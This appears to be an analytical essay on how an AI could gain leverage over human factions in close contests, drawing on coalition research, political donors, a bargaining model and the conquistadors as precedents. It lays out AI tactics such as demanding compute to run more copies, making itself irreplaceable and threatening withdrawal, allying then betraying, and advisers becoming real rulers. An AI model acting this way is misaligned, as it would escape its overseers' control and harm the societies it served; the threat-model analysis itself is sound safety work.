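Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, analysed 308 coalition governments in 16 countries and found that how many ministries a party gets depends heavily on how many seats it has. On average, a party with 4% more seats gets about 3% more ministries, which favours small parties. For the party with 10 of the coalition's 55 seats, or 18%, their estimates imply about 26% of the ministries, which is more than its share of the seats but much less than half.

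One likely reason is that the small party is easy to replace, since the two large parties could govern together. But Martin and Vanberg did not directly test the effect of being pivotal, and they found that the link between seats and ministries varied considerably between governments. Small parties may also accept policies in place of some ministries.

### Why being useful may be enough

When the prize is very large, even a small increase in the chance of winning it is valuable. If control of a government is worth $1 trillion to a faction, help that adds a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning is worth $1 billion. An AI might also want things the faction can easily give up. A government that lets an AI use idle computers at night loses almost nothing, but the AI could run more copies of itself on them.

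A leader may concede more for an AI's help than that help is worth to their side as a whole. A president who expects to go to prison after losing office has a strong personal reason to accept dangerous terms, but the whole country would be harmed if the AI later escaped control.

An AI can also become harder to replace during a long contest. At the start of a war, an army might replace its AI planner with another product and lower its chance of winning by only one percentage point. Two years later, the officers who used to plan may have left, and other systems may depend on the AI. Removing it might then cut the army's chance from 57% to 40%. A threat to withdraw would put 17 percentage points at stake, although the AI never added more than 7. The army could reduce this risk by having human planners keep practicing or by using two unrelated systems.

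A side may be able to do without any one of its helpers but not all of them at once. Suppose it has ten equally useful units and needs any nine of them to win. No single unit provides much leverage, because the side would win without it. But if the same AI runs all ten, it can withdraw them all at once. Each department that adopted the AI might see it as an ordinary tool and not notice that the whole side now depended on it.

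A single AI can also take part in many contests. If it adds two percentage points to a side's chance of winning in each of 50 contests, it reverses one result on average. If the contests are independent, it has about a 64% chance of reversing at least one. If all 50 were even before it helped, an average of 26 of the sides it helped would win, 25 of which would have won anyway. Nobody could tell which side won because of its help, so it could claim credit with all the winners.

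Political donors already do something similar. Fairshake, a network of political committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 US midterm cycle. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Someone picking sides in those 18 races by coin toss would do at least that well about 41% of the time. So the record is no evidence that Fairshake's money changed results, although it might be if many of the candidates started behind.

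White attributes much of the network's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of it. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won. White thinks the network is now much less dominant. A helper can therefore gain leverage from a reputation for being decisive, even an undeserved one, but an expensive public failure can damage that reputation.

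Committees funded by AI companies' executives and investors had less success. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that committees that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published before the general election, found that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two networks with different views on regulation had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single candidate in a New York primary. Voters' hostility to the industry probably made open support from it less useful. An AI that quietly helped campaigns with their ordinary work would not face the same problem.

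### What weakens leverage in a close contest

Because bargaining happens before the result is known, a helper with a 2% chance of deciding an election can charge at most 2% of what winning is worth, even if it later turns out to have supplied the winning votes. By then the candidate has already won and has no reason to pay more, unless they will need the helper again.

A side will also give up less in exchange for help whose effect it can't measure. If it thinks an AI is equally likely to add seven points or none, the help is worth only 3.5 points to it. A free trial would show how much the AI helps only where the side can count the results, such as drone hits.

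When many helpers are decisive, they have to share the reward. Suppose a side needs all ten of its supporters to win a prize worth 100. Each supporter could threaten to leave and make the side lose the whole prize, but the side can pay them at most 10 each on average. A supporter who demands much more may cause the alliance to collapse.

The reward may also never arrive, because nobody can force the winner to keep its promise. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three rivals who cannot make binding promises. Any two can join forces against the third, and the survivors can then fight each other. The Tullock function gives each side's chance of winning a fight, and a higher exponent γ makes the stronger side more likely to win. In peace, each rival's share of the benefits equals its share of the power.

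In an AI version of this model, a ruling faction might hold 37% of the power, an AI 33% and a weaker faction 30%. At γ = 2, the AI and the weaker faction together beat the ruling faction 74% of the time. If they win, the weaker faction then beats the AI 45% of the time, so its overall chance of taking everything is about 34%. This exceeds its 30% share in peace, so the weaker faction joins the AI even though it expects to fight the AI afterwards.

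At γ = 10, the two allies almost always beat the ruling faction, but the AI usually wins the second fight. The weaker faction's overall chance is only 28%, so it does better to refuse the alliance. Expecting betrayal therefore prevents an alliance only in some cases, and people may accept a dangerous ally because they hope to be lucky later.

Joseph Stalin's rise is one of Polborn and Polborn's examples. He first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin's group to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally turned on Bukharin's group. His gains from these alliances depended less on what his partners had promised him than on how strong he was once their common enemy was gone.

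### The conquistadors as a precedent

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a longer version of Carl Shulman's comparison between AI and the Spanish conquistadors. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His three cases suggest that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger society by exploiting its divisions.

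Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He allied with the Tlaxcalans and other peoples who resented Aztec rule. For his final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

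Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, near the end of a civil war. He took the emperor hostage, later killed him, and allied with some Inca generals to seize the city of Cuzco. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized several of the main trading ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of local allies, even though some of his enemies had more cannons.

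Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had experience of conquest, which he believes made them better at choosing allies and judging when they could break a promise. Pizarro, for example, seems to have copied Cortés's tactic of taking the emperor hostage.

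### Disease, weapons and failed expeditions

Several readers objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, did more to defeat the Aztecs and Incas than strategy did. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it also killed his native allies, and that the defenders still fought hard in 1521. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading several histories.

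His reply is more convincing for Mexico than for Peru. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought for the throne. So even if disease did not defeat the Inca armies directly, it helped cause the division that Pizarro exploited.

The advantage in weapons may not have been modest either. The military historian Bret Devereaux describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, because they lacked horses, steel and tight infantry formations. Kokotajlo answered that he already considered technology the main factor. But if Devereaux is right, Cortés and Pizarro are poor evidence of what a slight advantage can achieve. Afonso's enemies were much closer to him in technology, but his warships were better than theirs,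 and he captured ports rather than empires.

Kokotajlo also argued that the conquistadors had few failures, so their success did not come merely from trying many times. But some of their failures were disastrous. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. Of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him, only four reached Mexico alive. Florida had no empire to seize and no local power that, like Tlaxcala, wanted to overthrow one. The failure supports Kokotajlo's point about the importance of local rivalries, but it makes success look less reliable than his three cases suggest.

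### Pivotal, useful or used

The historian Matthew Restall and others object to the idea that a few Spaniards directed their native allies. Tlaxcala was an independent state almost surrounded by Aztec territory and had its own reasons for wanting to destroy the Aztecs. On this view, the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards used them.

The balance between them changed during the war. In the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, the Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed his army, but they took it in. The Tlaxcalans were then the pivotal helper, and the Spaniards had little to bargain with.

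By 1521 the Spaniards were probably pivotal too, even though they made up only about 1% of the attacking army. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. The Spaniards supplied cannons and 13 boats that helped cut off the city. They also gave city-states that distrusted one another a common partner. Tlaxcala might still have taken the city without them, especially after smallpox reached it.

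Cortés and his men were also hard to replace. Narváez had arrived in 1520 with about twice as many soldiers, so anyone in Mexico who wanted European weapons and horses briefly had a second possible supplier. The Aztec emperor had already exchanged messages with Narváez when Cortés defeated him in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors, which left Cortés as the only supplier.

Being pivotal does not explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico, because their native allies were also pivotal and far more numerous. The Spaniards later broke their treaties, and the allies never united to stop them. More Spaniards kept arriving by sea, while epidemics kept killing the native population. Kokotajlo suggested that disease might have made the betrayal possible. Tlaxcala got some lasting benefits, including its own local government, but became part of the Spanish empire.

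An AI that helped one human side win could be in a similar position if it kept getting stronger afterwards, for example by running more copies of itself. Its allies could then lose control even if they had negotiated good terms. The comparison is imperfect, because the Tlaxcalans had no earlier conquest of this kind to learn from, whereas people today can study what happened to them. Kokotajlo contrasted the Aztecs with nineteenth-century Japan, whose government had followed events abroad and learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming. Japan remained independent and modernised its army.

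### When the contest need not be close

All these arguments about leverage depend on the help being limited. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes an extreme case in which the leading AI project pulls far ahead of its rivals and one person has millions of superintelligent systems working to seize power. That person could win despite starting with far fewer soldiers and much less money than the government.

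Nearly any group could win with such an AI's support, so the AI would be pivotal even in very uneven contests. Suppose five factions want the same prize, and whichever one gets the AI will win. The AI could keep almost the whole prize, because each faction would rather offer that much than let a rival have the AI. If every faction could choose among several equally capable AIs that did not cooperate, no AI could demand much of the prize. An AI's share would depend on how many substitutes it had, however unequal the factions were.

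The faction that got the AI would also struggle to supervise it. A small group planning an illegal seizure of power cannot easily ask outsiders to check its AI, because most of them would oppose the plan. The AI might eventually be able to take power for itself, and need people only for tasks that it could not yet do or that others would accept only from a human. Kokotajlo imagined a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not. The side with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who rebel.
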